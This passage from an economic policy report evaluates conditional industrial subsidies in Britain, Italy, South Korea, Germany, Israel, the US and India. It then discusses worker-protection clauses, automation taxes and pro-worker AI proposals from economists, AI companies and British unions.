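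The classification is rough. For most of the measures, "large" means above the median country, so about half of all countries will fall short however much they all improve. It also places Japan among the countries without fiscal space. Fernandes and Reed present it as a guide and leave governments to judge whether their own resources are sufficient. They do not promise large gains even when a government chooses well. One study they cite estimates a gain of 0.6 to 2.1 percent of GDP from correcting a classic market failure, in which firms ignore the benefits they bring to other industries.

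Venugopalan points out that the World Bank's report covers which tools to use in much more depth than how to structure the deal with firms. Both choices depend on the government's administrative capacity. A conditional production subsidy needs a lot of it, because officials have to set terms for individual firms and then monitor them. A ministry with few inspectors would do better with conditions that are easy to check. For instance, it could lease a plot in an industrial park on the condition that the firm builds a factory there within two years. One official could verify that by visiting the site, and the state would still own the land if the firm had built nothing.

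## What conditional programmes have achieved

Britain and Italy both ran large grant programmes that held back part of the money until firms had delivered what they promised. Economists have evaluated both with methods that come close to an experiment. The evidence on most other conditional programmes is weaker, because researchers lacked a good comparison group or the conditions are unclear.

| Programme | Main condition | Basis of the evidence | Jobs | Productivity |
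|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Regional Selective Assistance | Create or protect jobs | Change in EU rules on regional aid | Up, but only at small firms | No effect |
| Italy's Law 488/92 | Complete the project on time | Firms just above and below the funding cutoff | Up 17% after six years | About constant |
| South Korea's heavy industry drive | Unclear | Targeted industries compared with others | Up | Output per worker up by more than 15% |
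| Germany's KfW building loans | Certified energy efficiency | Totals for the supported projects | 51,000 to 64,000, not causal | No estimate |
| Israel's R&D grants | Manufacture in Israel and pay royalties | Link between grants and companies' own R&D | No estimate | No estimate |

### British grants with job targets

Regional Selective Assistance was Britain's main business support scheme around the turn of the century. It gave firms, mostly manufacturers, grants towards buildings and machinery in areas with high unemployment. Its purpose was to create and protect jobs, and productivity became an official goal only in 2004. Criscuolo, Martin and colleagues (2019) estimated its effects in *Some causal effects of an industrial policy*.

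The conditions were fairly strict, as Criscuolo and colleagues describe in an online appendix. A firm normally had to show that its project would create jobs or save existing ones, and that it needed the grant to proceed as planned. It could not commit to the project before receiving a formal offer. The government first paid the minimum needed to start the project. It made further payments only after the firm had created or protected the jobs and spent its own money, and officials normally visited once a year. What Works Growth's case study *Area based initiatives* adds that firms had to pay 65 percent of the cost and sell mainly to national or international markets. The market requirement made it less likely that a subsidised firm would take customers from nearby firms.

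Criscuolo and colleagues studied the grants using a change in EU rules in 2000, which altered how much of an investment the government could subsidise in each area. Comparing areas that got grants with areas that did not would be misleading, because the government sent the money to places that were already struggling. The researchers used data on each area from before 1993 to predict its maximum subsidy under the old and new rules. Both predictions used the same data, so only the rules could make them differ.

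Raising the maximum subsidy by 10 percentage points increased manufacturing employment by 10 percent. For example, raising it from 20 to 30 percent of the investment would add about 100 jobs in an area with 1,000 manufacturing jobs. Unemployment also fell, but total factor productivity did not change. Mazzucato and Rodrik report that the study found no sign that the jobs had come from neighbouring areas without grants.

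All of the additional jobs were at small firms. Large companies had to meet the same job targets and show the same need for money, but they accepted the grants without expanding. This is probably because a large company has many projects under way and can seek a grant for one that it would have carried out anyway. An inspector can count 50 new workers at the factory, but cannot observe how many the company would have hired without the grant. Jobs that a firm claims to have protected are even harder to check, because the inspector has to judge whether they were ever in danger.

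The British results are therefore evidence that a firm can comply fully with a job condition without creating any additional jobs. They do not show whether the condition helped at small firms, because the rule change altered the amount of money on offer but not the conditions. The 10 percent figure is the effect of more money in a programme that already had conditions.

### Italian grants and the cost of political discretion

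Italy's Law 488/92 financed 77,000 investment projects between 1996 and 2007, at a cost of nearly €26 billion in 2010 prices. About 85 percent of the money went to the poorer South. Firms ranked higher if they put in more of their own money, promised more jobs and asked for less than the maximum subsidy.

The ministry paid each grant in three equal parts. It released the second only after the firm had completed two thirds of the project, and the third only after the project was finished. A firm that missed a milestone lost the remaining payments and might have to return the earlier ones and pay a fine. The conditions were enforced to some extent. About a fifth of the projects that qualified never received funding, for reasons that included missing documents, breaches of labour law and large departures from the figures the firm had promised.

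Each region funded projects from the top of its ranking until the money ran out. Firms that narrowly qualified were much like firms that narrowly missed, so later differences between them are probably due to the grant. *Making Subsidies Work* (Cingano, Palomba and colleagues, 2025) uses this comparison, called regression discontinuity, on more than 40,000 projects. Firms just above the cutoff invested 43 percent more over three years than firms just below it. They employed 11 percent more people after three years and 17 percent more after six. These figures include qualifying firms that never got the money, so the effect on firms that did was probably larger.

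Revenue and value added grew by about as much as employment, so productivity stayed roughly the same. Cerqua and Pellegrini (2014), in *Do Subsidies to Private Capital Boost Firms' Growth?*, also found gains in employment, investment and turnover but a "mostly negligible" effect on productivity. An older, less favourable study by Bronzini and de Blasio concluded that firms had mainly brought forward investments they had already planned. Cingano and colleagues' results are more convincing because they cover far more firms and the employment gain kept growing after the payments ended.

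Cingano and colleagues found that other firms in the same local labour markets did not shrink as a result. But the jobs were expensive, at €178,000 each over six years. Each job cost €68,000 in the North and Centre and €241,000 in the South. A euro of subsidy produced about one euro of investment in the South, compared with nearly three further north.

From 1998, regional politicians could award extra points to particular towns, industries and types of investment, but they had to set the points before they knew who would apply. Their choices favoured smaller firms, which tended to ask for more money, and places with high youth unemployment. The firms they favoured grew as fast in percentage terms as those that scored well on the objective criteria, but added fewer jobs per euro. A 16 percent increase in employment means eight more jobs at a firm with 50 employees and fewer than two at a firm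 with ten.

Cingano and colleagues estimated how the cost per job would have changed if the ministry had ranked the same applications differently. The following figures are their percentage changes applied to the actual cost of €178,000 per job.

| Basis of the ranking | Cost per additional job |
|---|---|
| Objective criteria only | about €158,000 |
| Actual mix of objective criteria and political priorities | €178,000 |
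| Political priorities only | about €253,000 |
| Estimated effect of each grant | less than €89,000 |

Some of the extra cost may be justified if a job in a depressed town is worth more to the public than one elsewhere. But political discretion was most harmful in the South, the region the programme was mainly meant to help. Judging by the last row, choosing the right firms could save much more than removing politics from the ranking. A ministry would struggle to achieve the whole saving, because it would have to know in advance which firms would respond best.

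The Italian and British results appear to conflict over firm size. *Granting more bang for the buck* (2023), an earlier paper by the same economists, found that larger Italian firms created jobs at a lower cost than smaller ones, whereas the British study found that large firms created none. One explanation is that "large" means different things in the two studies. Half of the Italian applicants had 12 employees or fewer, so a firm that was large for that group could still have trouble raising money.

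A subsidy can create jobs without a job condition. The Finnish machinery grants did not require firms to hire, and they cost only about €40,000 per additional job. This does not show that the Italian conditions were wasteful, because the two programmes supported different kinds of firms in very different regions.

### South Korea's exports and heavy industry

South Korea's exports grew from about 1 percent of GDP in 1960 to more than 10 percent by the end of the decade, while the government set export targets for firms and gave exporters cheap credit. The targets may have contributed, but the government also reformed its exchange-rate policy, and the US military bought Korean goods for the Vietnam War. Lane (2025), in *Manufacturing Revolutions*, notes that before 1973 the government offered export incentives almost uniformly across industries. That makes their effect hard to measure, because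 no obvious group of industries went without them.

As part of its export drive, South Korea ran export promotion offices in 87 countries between 1965 and 2000 and regularly moved managers between them. Barteska and Lee (2025), in *Personnel Is Policy (Implementation)*, used these moves to separate the effect of a manager's ability from that of the country's circumstances. The offices raised exports by 38 percent on average. A manager one standard deviation above average in ability, or better than roughly five in six managers, raised them by a further 37 percent. Under a manager equally far below average, the policy had almost no effect. The offices helped exporters without imposing conditions on them, but conditions also depend on capable officials.

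The evidence is better for the heavy industry drive of 1973 to 1979. After President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would no longer give its Asian allies direct military support, South Korea's government wanted the industrial base to make its own weapons. It targeted steel, other metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals. Firms in these industries got subsidised loans at interest rates about 5 percentage points below the usual level, as well as tax breaks and exemptions from import duties.

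Lane compared these industries with the rest of Korean manufacturing before, during and after the drive. The targeted industries' output grew over 100 percent more, and their output per worker over 15 percent more. Employment also rose. The targeted industries became more competitive abroad, as did industries that bought their products. Some of these gains appeared only after the drive ended, so an evaluation in 1979 would have missed them. *The Long-Term Effects of Industrial Policy* (Choi and Levchenko, 2021) found that subsidised firms were still larger than other firms 30 years later.

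Two checks by Lane make it less likely that the government just picked industries that were about to grow anyway, which was a risk because it was partly copying Japan. Targeted and other industries had followed similar paths before 1973, and the result held when Lane also compared Korean industries with the same industries in other countries. Foreign lenders had not expected success. The World Bank had helped to block an earlier steel mill in 1969 because it thought the country "had no comparative advantage" in steel.

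South Korea's is the only programme in the first table with good evidence of higher productivity. Supporters of conditions often credit the discipline that the state imposed on firms. Yet Mazzucato and Rodrik, who favour conditions, describe the specific terms of the heavy industry programme as "unclear". The government watched firms' investment and exports closely, but it also undermined discipline by rescuing companies in financial trouble. Lane's estimates measure the effect of the whole package, including cheap loans, tax breaks, duty exemptions and any penalties for failure. They are equally consistent with discipline having made the subsidies work and with cheap loans having produced most of the gains.

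The programme also had drawbacks that a comparison of industries does not measure. It helped a few family-controlled conglomerates, the chaebols, become so large that later governments could hardly let them fail. Few governments today could direct half of all domestic credit into subsidised loans, as South Korea's did at the time.

### Loan relief in Germany and royalties in Israel

The German state bank KfW cancelled up to 25 percent of its loan for a new energy-efficient building after an expert had certified the result. The share was larger for buildings that met higher standards. KfW offered to cancel up to 40 percent of the loan for renovations, which usually cost more.

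Mazzucato and Rodrik report that the programme lent about €100 billion and that projects it supported accounted for around 64,000 full-time jobs, or 51,000 after an adjustment. One evaluation concluded that the government got back about €4 for every euro it spent, through taxes, social contributions and lower spending on unemployment.

None of these figures is a causal estimate of the condition's effect. If a company would have put up an efficient office building without the loan, the totals would still include its builders' jobs and taxes. Demand for the loans exceeded the budget by more than €5 billion in 2022, which shows that the terms were attractive, but not whether the programme changed many plans or subsidised plans people already had. Germany later made one of the standards the legal minimum for new buildings and stopped subsidising it. A legal requirement can achieve the same efficiency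 without a subsidy, though the owner then bears the higher cost.

Israel's scheme gives companies grants of up to half the cost of an approved R&D project. If the resulting product earns money, the company pays royalties that start at 3 percent of sales and continue until it has repaid the grant with interest. At that rate, a company with a $1 million grant and annual sales of $5 million would pay $150,000 a year, so repayment would take nearly seven years even without interest.

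The company also has to manufacture the product in Israel. If it moves production abroad, it may have to repay up to three times the grant, or $3 million in this example. Some economists object that the rule prevents firms from manufacturing where it is cheapest. The rule may keep factory jobs in Israel but also lower productivity. The evidence that Mazzucato and Rodrik cite does not measure either effect.

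Saul Lach found that each additional dollar of R&D subsidy in Israel was associated with a long-run increase of 41 cents in the R&D that companies paid for themselves. His estimate covers the grants as a whole, so we cannot tell from it whether the royalties or the manufacturing rule helped. Israel also produces unusually many patents and start-ups for its size, but these have many possible causes, including skilled immigration, military research and foreign investment, so they are not good evidence that the grant terms worked.

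### Newer programmes in Europe, America and India

There is more evidence about how the EU's Important Projects of Common European Interest are administered than about their results. Schmitz describes four- to five-year approvals, uneven participation and projects kept small to avoid clawbacks, but gives no estimate of jobs or productivity. Slow approval also reduces a project's value. At an interest rate of 7 percent, a project that would be worth €100 million if it started today is worth only about €74 million if it starts four and a half years later. The loss is smaller where companies can begin before approval, as in Germany.

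The US CHIPS Act of 2022 attached unusually wide social conditions to its subsidies for semiconductor factories. In their 2023 summary, Mazzucato and Rodrik list commitments to train workers and, in some cases, to provide childcare and promote women, as well as a five-year ban on paying dividends and buying back shares. Childcare could help a factory recruit parents in a tight labour market, so it may serve the company's interests as well as the government's.

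These agreements were easier to change than their length suggested. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take a stake of about 10 percent in Intel in return for $8.9 billion in grants that it had awarded the company but not yet paid. Intel announced that the deal would remove the clawback and profit-sharing terms from the $2.2 billion in grants it had already received. The revised agreement also dropped the project milestones, though it still barred Intel from using the money for dividends or buybacks.

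Taxpayers may earn more from the shares than they would have from profit-sharing. But the government took no seat on Intel's board, and it gave up the power to withhold payments if Intel fell behind. The change doesn't show whether the original conditions would have worked. Chip factories take years to build and staff, and the law gives the Commerce Department up to four years after a project's first payment to audit it.

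India has tried subsidising both output and jobs. Its production-linked incentives, which began in 2020, give manufacturers a percentage of the increase in their sales of goods made in India. Its employment-linked incentive, approved in July 2025, pays employers up to 3,000 rupees a month for each additional worker they keep for at least six months. These payments last for two years, or four in manufacturing. People in their first formal job can also receive up to 15,000 rupees, in two instalments.

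If a factory can raise its annual sales by 100 million rupees either by installing robots or by hiring 200 people, a 5 percent production incentive pays 5 million rupees in both cases, so it does not affect the choice. The employment incentive pays only if the factory hires, at up to 3,000 rupees a month per new worker, or 7.2 million rupees a year for all 200. This makes labour cheaper relative to machines, which may help employment at the expense of output per worker.

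Under Mazzucato and Rodrik's narrow definition, neither scheme is conditional in its main purpose, since each pays for the behaviour it is meant to encourage. The requirement to keep workers for six months is closer to a true condition. As with Britain's large companies, some of the firms India pays would have expanded anyway, so counting jobs at subsidised factories cannot show how many the money created.

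### Losses in other countries

National evaluations usually leave out foreign workers and firms. Yet some of the sales that British and Korean firms gained with public support would probably have gone to firms abroad otherwise.

The IMF working paper *Industrial Policy and Trade Tensions in Strategic Sectors* (Rotunno, Ruta and Verma, July 2026) estimates these effects with a model of world trade, inferring the size of subsidies from the number each government introduced between 2015 and 2023. Subsidies, especially China's, raised net exports in strategic industries and reduced exports from competing economies. American and European subsidies had similar but smaller effects, because those governments put relatively more of their support into other industries.

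The model includes economies of scale, so an industry becomes more productive as it grows. A subsidy can therefore give a country a lasting advantage, but the same industry shrinks elsewhere and may become less productive there. Rotunno and colleagues conclude that recent subsidies and import tariffs together have reduced global welfare. Tariffs offset part of the subsidies' effect on trade, but they also raise costs for buyers.

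This is a simulation, so its results depend on how strong the economies of scale are and how accurately a count of subsidies reflects their value. It also leaves out the conditions attached to each subsidy. Conditions could make the international problem worse, since a domestic production requirement is designed to keep work from moving abroad. They could also reduce it, for example by requiring firms to share a new technology with foreign producers.

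### Separating the condition from the money

Nearly all of these studies compare firms, areas or industries that received more support with others that received less. To measure the effect of a condition, researchers would have to compare firms offered the same money on different terms.

Suppose a ministry divides 300 similar firms at random into three equal groups. The first gets nothing, the second is offered a grant without conditions, and the third is offered the same grant on condition that it trains its staff. Three years later the firms employ an average of 50, 55 and 57 people. Evaluators of the conditional grant would ordinarily compare the third group with the first and report a gain of seven jobs per firm, but five of those jobs come from the money and only two from the condition. If the third group had averaged 54, the programme would still look successful, although the condition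 had reduced employment by one job per firm.

The averages have to include firms that turn the offer down. If 30 firms in the third group refuse the grant because the training is too expensive, leaving them out would hide one of the main drawbacks of attaching a condition.

None of the evaluations of the British, Italian and Korean programmes makes this comparison. Mazzucato and Rodrik set out to describe conditions, not to establish their effects. Bulfone and colleagues present their work as a foundation for "future causal research on conditionality". The Italian estimates for politicians' priorities come closer because they compare different rules within one programme. However, those rules determined which firms got the money, not how they had to use it.

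Researchers can sometimes use a threshold in the rules in place of an experiment, by comparing companies just above it with companies just below. This would work poorly for the €50 million threshold at which the EU's clawback rules begin, because some companies deliberately stay below it. Companies that expect large profits have the most to lose from a clawback, so the two groups would differ from the start.

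The closest evidence comes from American states, which have offered employers many different tax credits for hiring. David Neumark and Diego Grijalva compared these credits and found that many had no detectable effect on employment. Credits that states could take back from employers who missed their job targets appeared to do better during the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis. This gives some support to such clawbacks, but states that write them into law may also choose employers more carefully or run their programmes better. Some credits also appeared to raise hiring much more than employment, which could happen if employers replaced existing workers to claim the money.

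A ministry with more good applicants than it can supervise closely could answer part of the question at low cost by giving them all the same grant and drawing lots to decide which firms receive the last third only after an inspection. Comparing the two groups would show whether holding back money leads to more jobs, higher productivity or only more paperwork.

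## Conditions meant to protect workers when technology is adopted

A government that wants its technology grants to protect workers has to decide which ones to protect. If it bans dismissals, current employees keep their jobs, but the firm can still shrink by not replacing those who leave, so applicants find fewer openings. Requiring a fixed number of jobs keeps positions opening up for applicants, but the firm may have to pay people it has no work for.

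### Six clauses and their weak points

| Clause | What the firm promises | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed headcount | To employ as many people as before | It may pay for labour it does not need |
| No compulsory dismissals | To shrink only through voluntary departures | Applicants find fewer openings |
| Retraining and redeployment | To train affected staff and offer them other posts | Attendance is easier to check than skill |
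| Worker consultation | To discuss the technology with staff beforehand | It can listen and change nothing |
| Profit-sharing | To pay staff part of the gain | Dismissed workers get no share |
| Payment for verified results | To deliver a result before the last instalment | The result might have come anyway |

Officials can easily check headcount and dismissals from payroll records, but conditions based on them may do little to protect workers. Large British firms met the job targets on their grants without adding jobs, and the French firms that bought robots could have done the same.

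Retraining works best alongside a ban on dismissals. Otherwise, a firm can train a machinist and then dismiss them. A firm that has to keep paying the machinist has its own reason to find them useful work.

Consulting workers costs little and may improve the technology too. *Building a Pro-Worker AI Innovation Strategy* (2025), by the TUC, the federation of British trade unions, reports that the Legal Aid Agency automated the assessment of barristers' fee claims without consulting its case workers. The system got 19 percent of claims wrong, compared with 3 percent for the case workers, and a union representative was central to identifying the problem. Case workers might have caught it earlier if they had been consulted. The TUC (2026) also argues that staff know where a new tool will be useful because they understand the tasks in a way that boards and suppliers do not.

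*The impact of AI on the workplace*, an OECD working paper based on surveys of employers and workers, links both training and consultation to better outcomes for workers. But employers who consult their staff may also treat them better in other ways, so requiring a reluctant firm to consult might achieve less.

Profit-sharing addresses the problem seen at Pakistani football makers, where cutters who could only lose from a new tool told the owners that it was no good. It protects pay more than jobs, though, and a large company can make its profits hard to verify by moving them between subsidiaries. Withholding the last payment can help enforce any of the other clauses, but it cannot fix a badly chosen target.

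### One firm under three sets of terms

Suppose a firm of 100 workers makes 1,000 units a year, and a subsidised technology lets 80 workers make the same number. The firm cuts its price and sales rise to 1,100 units, which takes 88 workers to make. About 5 percent of the staff leave each year for their own reasons. If the firm replaces none of them, its workforce falls to 95 after one year, about 90 after two, and 88 during the third.

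The table compares three versions of the subsidy. With no conditions, the firm dismisses 12 people at once and then replaces everyone who leaves. Under a headcount freeze, it has to keep 100 people on the payroll. Under the third version, it cannot dismiss anyone and must retrain staff whose work changes. Sales are the same in all three cases.

| | No conditions | Headcount freeze | No dismissals, with retraining |
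|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll after one year | 88 | 100 | 95 |
| Payroll after three years | 88 | 100 | 88 |
| Units per worker after one year | 12.5 | 11.0 | 11.6 |
| Units per worker after three years | 12.5 | 11.0 | 12.5 |
| Workers dismissed | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Openings for applicants over three years | about 13 | 15 | about 2 |

Under the no-dismissal clause, the firm gets the full productivity gain two to three years late, and 12 people avoid dismissal. Most of the burden falls on applicants, who find about 11 fewer openings than if the firm had dismissed people, and 13 fewer than if it had never bought the technology. This matters for AI because firms already seem to be cutting junior hiring more than they are dismissing experienced staff. A government could also require a minimum number of trainee posts, but the payroll would then take longer to reach 88.

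If each worker costs €40,000 a year, the headcount freeze costs the firm €480,000 a year for as long as it lasts. The no-dismissal clause costs about €590,000 in total, nearly all of it in the first two years, plus the cost of the courses. The firm saves any redundancy pay it would have owed. Under this report's working definition, the 12 dismissals are avoidable if the technology is still profitable after those costs. The loss of the 12 posts is probably unavoidable, because the firm could only keep them by paying people with nothing to make. Cutting its price further might bring in more work, but the firm would have to sell 1,250 units to occupy all 100 workers, and it would take some of those orders from competitors whose workers have no such protection.

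The firm can afford the clause here because the technology is modest and staff leave fairly often. If only 2 percent left each year, the firm would not get down to 88 workers until the seventh year. If the technology let 50 people make 1,000 units, the firm would need 55 workers for its higher sales and would not get down to that number until the twelfth year at 5 percent turnover. People also leave their jobs less often when other jobs are scarce, so turnover would slow if many firms automated at once.

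### Do taxes favour machines over people?

Taxes also influence whether a firm replaces people, and unlike grant conditions, they affect firms that receive no grants. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimate that the United States taxes labour at an effective rate of 25.5 to 33.5 percent. The rate on equipment and software fell from about 20 percent in 2000 to 10 percent in the 2010s and 5 percent after the 2017 tax reform. More generous depreciation rules account for about half of the decline.

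The argument applies to tasks that a firm is barely willing to automate. Suppose a worker can do a task for $100, including $28 in taxes, and would have accepted as little as $65 after tax. A machine can do it for $99, including $5 in taxes. The firm buys the machine to save $1. But the machine uses $94 worth of resources, while the worker would have given up only $65 worth of time. If the worker finds no other job, society spends $29 more on the task. Most of that loss falls on the government and the worker, so the firm has no reason to consider it.

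This is so-so automation because the machine saves so little. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, the best tax rates would be about 18 percent on labour and 27 percent on capital. The labour rate is lower because problems in the labour market, such as bargained wages above what unemployed people would accept, already hold employment down. Moving to those rates would raise employment by 4 percent, but the overall welfare gain would be equivalent to only 0.38 percent of consumption.

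If the government could not change the rates that much, the best policy in the model would be a tax of about 10 percent on automation itself. Firms would then automate a task only if doing so cut its cost by more than 10 percent, and employment would rise by 1.1 percent. Unlike a tax on all machines, this tax would not apply to a faster machine for a task that machines already do. Such a machine displaces nobody, so the best combination in the model is a slightly lower general tax on capital and a higher automation tax.

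In *Increasing the Tax Burden on Capital Investment and Automation Hurts Workers*, an article for the Tax Foundation, an American think tank, Watson disputes both the measurements and the remedy. Watson points out that firms can already deduct wages from their profits immediately, so allowing the same for equipment only treats the two alike. Watson also distinguishes the average tax on capital from the tax on an investment that just breaks even. Suppose profits are taxed at 21 percent and a $100 machine returns $107 a year later. An immediate deduction saves the firm $21, so the machine costs it $79. The $107 leaves $84.53 after tax, a 7 percent return on $79, which is the same return the firm would have earned without the tax.

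The arithmetic is right, but it covers only the tax on company profits. Wages are also subject to payroll and personal income taxes, but machines are not, so equal deductions do not make the total tax equal. Watson's other figures are harder to reconcile with the argument. Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, using a broader measure, found that by 2018 labour taxes were only slightly higher than capital taxes. A study of 17 countries found that robots raised productivity and wages without changing total hours worked, although low-skilled workers may have lost out.

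The strongest practical objection to the proposal is that the American factories that gained most from bonus depreciation, a tax break, hired more people, especially production workers. Brookings' *Does the U.S. Tax Code Favor Automation* summarises the proposal as focusing particularly on reducing that tax break. Acemoglu and colleagues can answer that lower labour taxes would have created more jobs, but their answer comes from a model, while the factories' hiring was observed. A tax aimed only at automation would avoid penalising useful equipment, but officials would have to tell the two apart, which is difficult when a machine such as the Finnish piston maker's robot arm both replaces some work and creates more.

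### Pro-worker AI

A government could also try to change which tools companies develop. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They illustrate the idea with the work of electricians:

| Type of technology | Example | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|
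| Makes workers better at their present tasks | Electric cable stripper | Ambiguous |
| Makes existing machines better | Lighter, faster cable stripper | Ambiguous |
| Automates tasks | Robot that installs cables | No |
| Creates new tasks | Fibre-optic networks | Yes |

A cable stripper makes electricians faster, but their pay can still fall if the price of an installation drops by more than the number of installations grows. Fibre-optic networks created work that needed expertise nobody had before. Other technologies let less expert people do work that used to require an expert. Acemoglu and colleagues call the effect of these technologies on workers ambiguous, because newcomers gain while experts face more competition.

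They also imagine three AI tools for aircraft maintenance. One directs an untrained person through every step, so airlines no longer need to pay for a mechanic's expertise. Another helps qualified mechanics diagnose difficult faults. The third trains qualified mechanics to maintain spacecraft, which is a growing field with few experts to displace.

Acemoglu and colleagues offer several reasons why firms might neglect pro-worker tools. One is that firms can profit from automation that wastes resources. Suppose a worker earns $60,000 but could earn only $45,000 elsewhere, and a machine can do the job for $50,000. The firm saves $10,000 by switching, but the economy spends $50,000 to free up labour worth $45,000. Developers also tend to build what their existing customers buy, and many AI researchers regard replacing human abilities as the field's highest goal. The evidence that firms neglect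 pro-worker tools is weaker than the theory, since Acemoglu and colleagues rely partly on what they call an "informal assessment".

The most concrete of their nine policy directions is to use public spending on health care and education. The American government pays for 43 percent of health care, so it could favour tools that help nurses take on more difficult work. It has changed hospitals' technology before, when financial incentives and penalties under a 2009 law helped raise the share of hospitals with electronic records from about 10 percent to nearly all in less than a decade. Acemoglu and colleagues would also direct research grants and prizes towards tools that support workers, build AI expertise in government, and equalise taxes on labour and equipment. Their other proposals are stronger competition policy, a greater say for workers, looser occupational licensing and legal protection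 for people whose expertise companies use to train AI.

In *WTF is pro-Worker AI*, the economist Joshua Gans objects that the definition contradicts itself. Expertise commands a high price because it is scarce, so a tool that gives more people the same ability can make it less valuable. Gans compares this with education. Literacy paid well when few people could read, and universal schooling removed that advantage, but nobody concludes that schools are bad for workers. Gans also wants the case for policy to start from a specific market failure, as the case for taxing pollution does, and sees no clear connection between the failures the paper discusses and the policies it lists.

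The contradiction is less serious than Gans suggests, because the value of expertise depends on demand as well as scarcity. Data science barely existed as an occupation two decades before 2024, when the United States had 246,000 data scientists with median pay of $113,000. Acemoglu and colleagues also say that a technology can fail their test and still be good for society, so they can support universal schooling without contradicting themselves. But Gans is right that the definition is hard to apply in advance. For example, Acemoglu and colleagues present an AI teaching assistant as pro-worker and say that schools "might ultimately want to hire more teachers", but the same tool might also let less qualified people teach.

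Other critics reject the aim of steering technology. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Mirage of "Pro-Worker AI" via Public Policy* (2026) argues that officials cannot foresee which inventions will create work. Its example is cash machines, which made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and moved tellers into customer service. ITIF's *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor* (2026) rejects nearly everything in the proposal. Noahpinion's *Why trying to "shape" AI innovation to protect workers is a bad idea* instead recommends giving workers more power and redistributing the gains.

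Acemoglu and colleagues also expect AI to be better at helping people than at replacing them, because a tool that works alone has to be nearly flawless, while one that advises a worker can make some mistakes. This argument is weaker now that AI systems can do longer tasks with little supervision. If AI keeps improving, a tool that supports a mechanic this year could replace one later, even if its purpose stayed the same.

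Employment clauses avoid part of this difficulty. An official who attaches a no-dismissal clause to a grant only has to check whether the firm dismissed workers, not predict whether a tool will help or replace them.

### What AI companies and British unions propose

In April 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published a 13-page paper of policy ideas. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes these ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". The paper suggests taxing capital more heavily, possibly including taxes related to automated labour. According to CFO Dive, it pairs higher taxes on capital gains or corporate income with incentives for firms to "retain, retrain, and invest in workers", modelled on tax credits for research. *Sam Altman's big pitch to fix the big AI mess sounds like Jamie Dimon's* (Angelo, 2026) reports that the paper also proposes a public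 fund that would give every American a stake in AI's growth.

OpenAI also wants governments to encourage trials of a 32-hour week with no loss of pay or output. Cutting the week from 40 hours to 32 without reducing output requires output per hour to rise by 25 percent, which the technology in the example achieves. All 100 workers could make 1,000 units working four days a week, and they would take the whole gain as free time. But the wage bill would not fall, so the firm would have no savings with which to pay for the technology or cut prices, and sales would stay at 1,000. OpenAI suggests "benefits bonuses" tied to productivity as well, NDTV reports, which would make it easier to divide the gain between staff, customers and the firm.

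Anthropic (2026), which makes the AI system Claude, proposes a tax credit lasting several years for companies that keep workers and move them into substantially different roles when they adopt AI. It acknowledges that such incentives can prop up unproductive firms and attract fraud. If the firm in the example received €5,000 for each worker it kept, it would collect €440,000 for the 88 it would have kept anyway. Keeping the other 12 would bring in another €60,000 but cost €480,000 in wages, so the credit would not lead the firm to keep more workers. A credit only for people who move into new roles would waste less money, but the firm could claim it by just changing their job titles.

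Both companies sell the technology whose effects they want governments to manage. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a New Deal* (2026) reports that a central question for many readers was how far to trust OpenAI's motives. That is a reason to examine the proposals closely, but it does not make them wrong. Neither company offers a trial of its retention incentive.

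In its statement launching its strategy, the TUC asks for firmer obligations, with conditions on the tens of billions of pounds of public money that Britain spends on AI research and development, so that the technology supports workers instead of deskilling or replacing them. The strategy also suggests conditions on grants for innovation and automation, partly to make employers train more, since British firms spend half as much per employee on training as the EU average. Public finance institutions, such as the National Wealth Fund, would make their support conditional on good jobs and buy shares in companies more often instead of lending to them.

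Conditions on research money are the hardest of these to write. A university laboratory that develops a machine-vision system cannot know whether a factory will use it to help inspectors or dismiss them. The TUC's proposal to involve unions in choosing research projects is more practical because it does not require the laboratory to predict how firms will use the results. Conditions on grants for automation are easier to enforce because the firm that receives the money also decides what happens to its staff.

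### Incentives for data centres

Much of the public support for AI goes to data centres, and not all of the conditions attached to it concern jobs. Virginia's tax code has exempted data-centre equipment from sales tax if the operator invests at least $150 million and creates 50 jobs that pay at least one and a half times the local average wage. This job requirement is small, at one job for every $3 million of the minimum investment.

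Brazil's Redata regime, which the government launched by provisional measure in September 2025, suspended federal taxes on data-centre equipment. In return, operators had to offer at least a tenth of their capacity to the domestic market, invest 2 percent of the equipment's value in research in Brazil, and meet standards for clean energy and water use. The conditions did not include a target for the number of jobs.

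Requiring data centres to create many more jobs would make little sense, because they need few people once running. The larger employment effects occur at the firms that buy their computing power, and neither set of conditions applies to those firms.

### Firms that take no subsidy

A condition influences a firm only if the firm wants the support attached to it. Suppose the firm in the example could get the same productivity gain from AI software costing €100,000 a year. A grant covering half the price would save it €50,000 a year, but avoiding dismissals would cost about €590,000. The firm would turn down the grant, buy the software and dismiss the 12 workers. Conditions therefore have the most influence when firms buy expensive machinery and the least when they buy cheap software, which is how most firms first use AI.

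Firms that accept the conditions can lose customers to competitors that refuse them and cut costs sooner. Anthropic makes a similar point about companies that choose to automate slowly. If unemployment reached about 10 percent, Anthropic would support regulations and incentives to manage the pace of displacement within firms, but only if they applied to every firm.

Collective bargaining can reach some firms that take no public money. In 2024 a European trade union federation and three employers' federations signed a declaration on AI in banking. It says that employers must provide the necessary training during working hours and that people must oversee decisions about hiring, promotion, performance evaluation and discipline. The Trades Union Congress (TUC) wants British law to bring new technology within the scope of bargaining, but it acknowledges that unions have few members in some of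 the industries most exposed to AI, including professional services.

Governments can also attach conditions to public contracts. About £14 billion a year of British public money goes to private technology suppliers, according to a parliamentary committee's report cited by the TUC. The TUC would require all public contractors to meet minimum standards on pay, training and union access. A company that refused would lose the contract, which can be worth much more than an AI grant. These requirements would not cover firms that sell nothing to the state.

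A law against dismissals would apply to every employer, but it would also make some of them more reluctant to hire, because they could not be sure of being able to cut staff later. It would also not stop a new company from starting with 55 people and AI and taking the customers of a firm with 100. The older firm might then have to close, even though the new company had dismissed nobody.

### Wage insurance and retraining open to all

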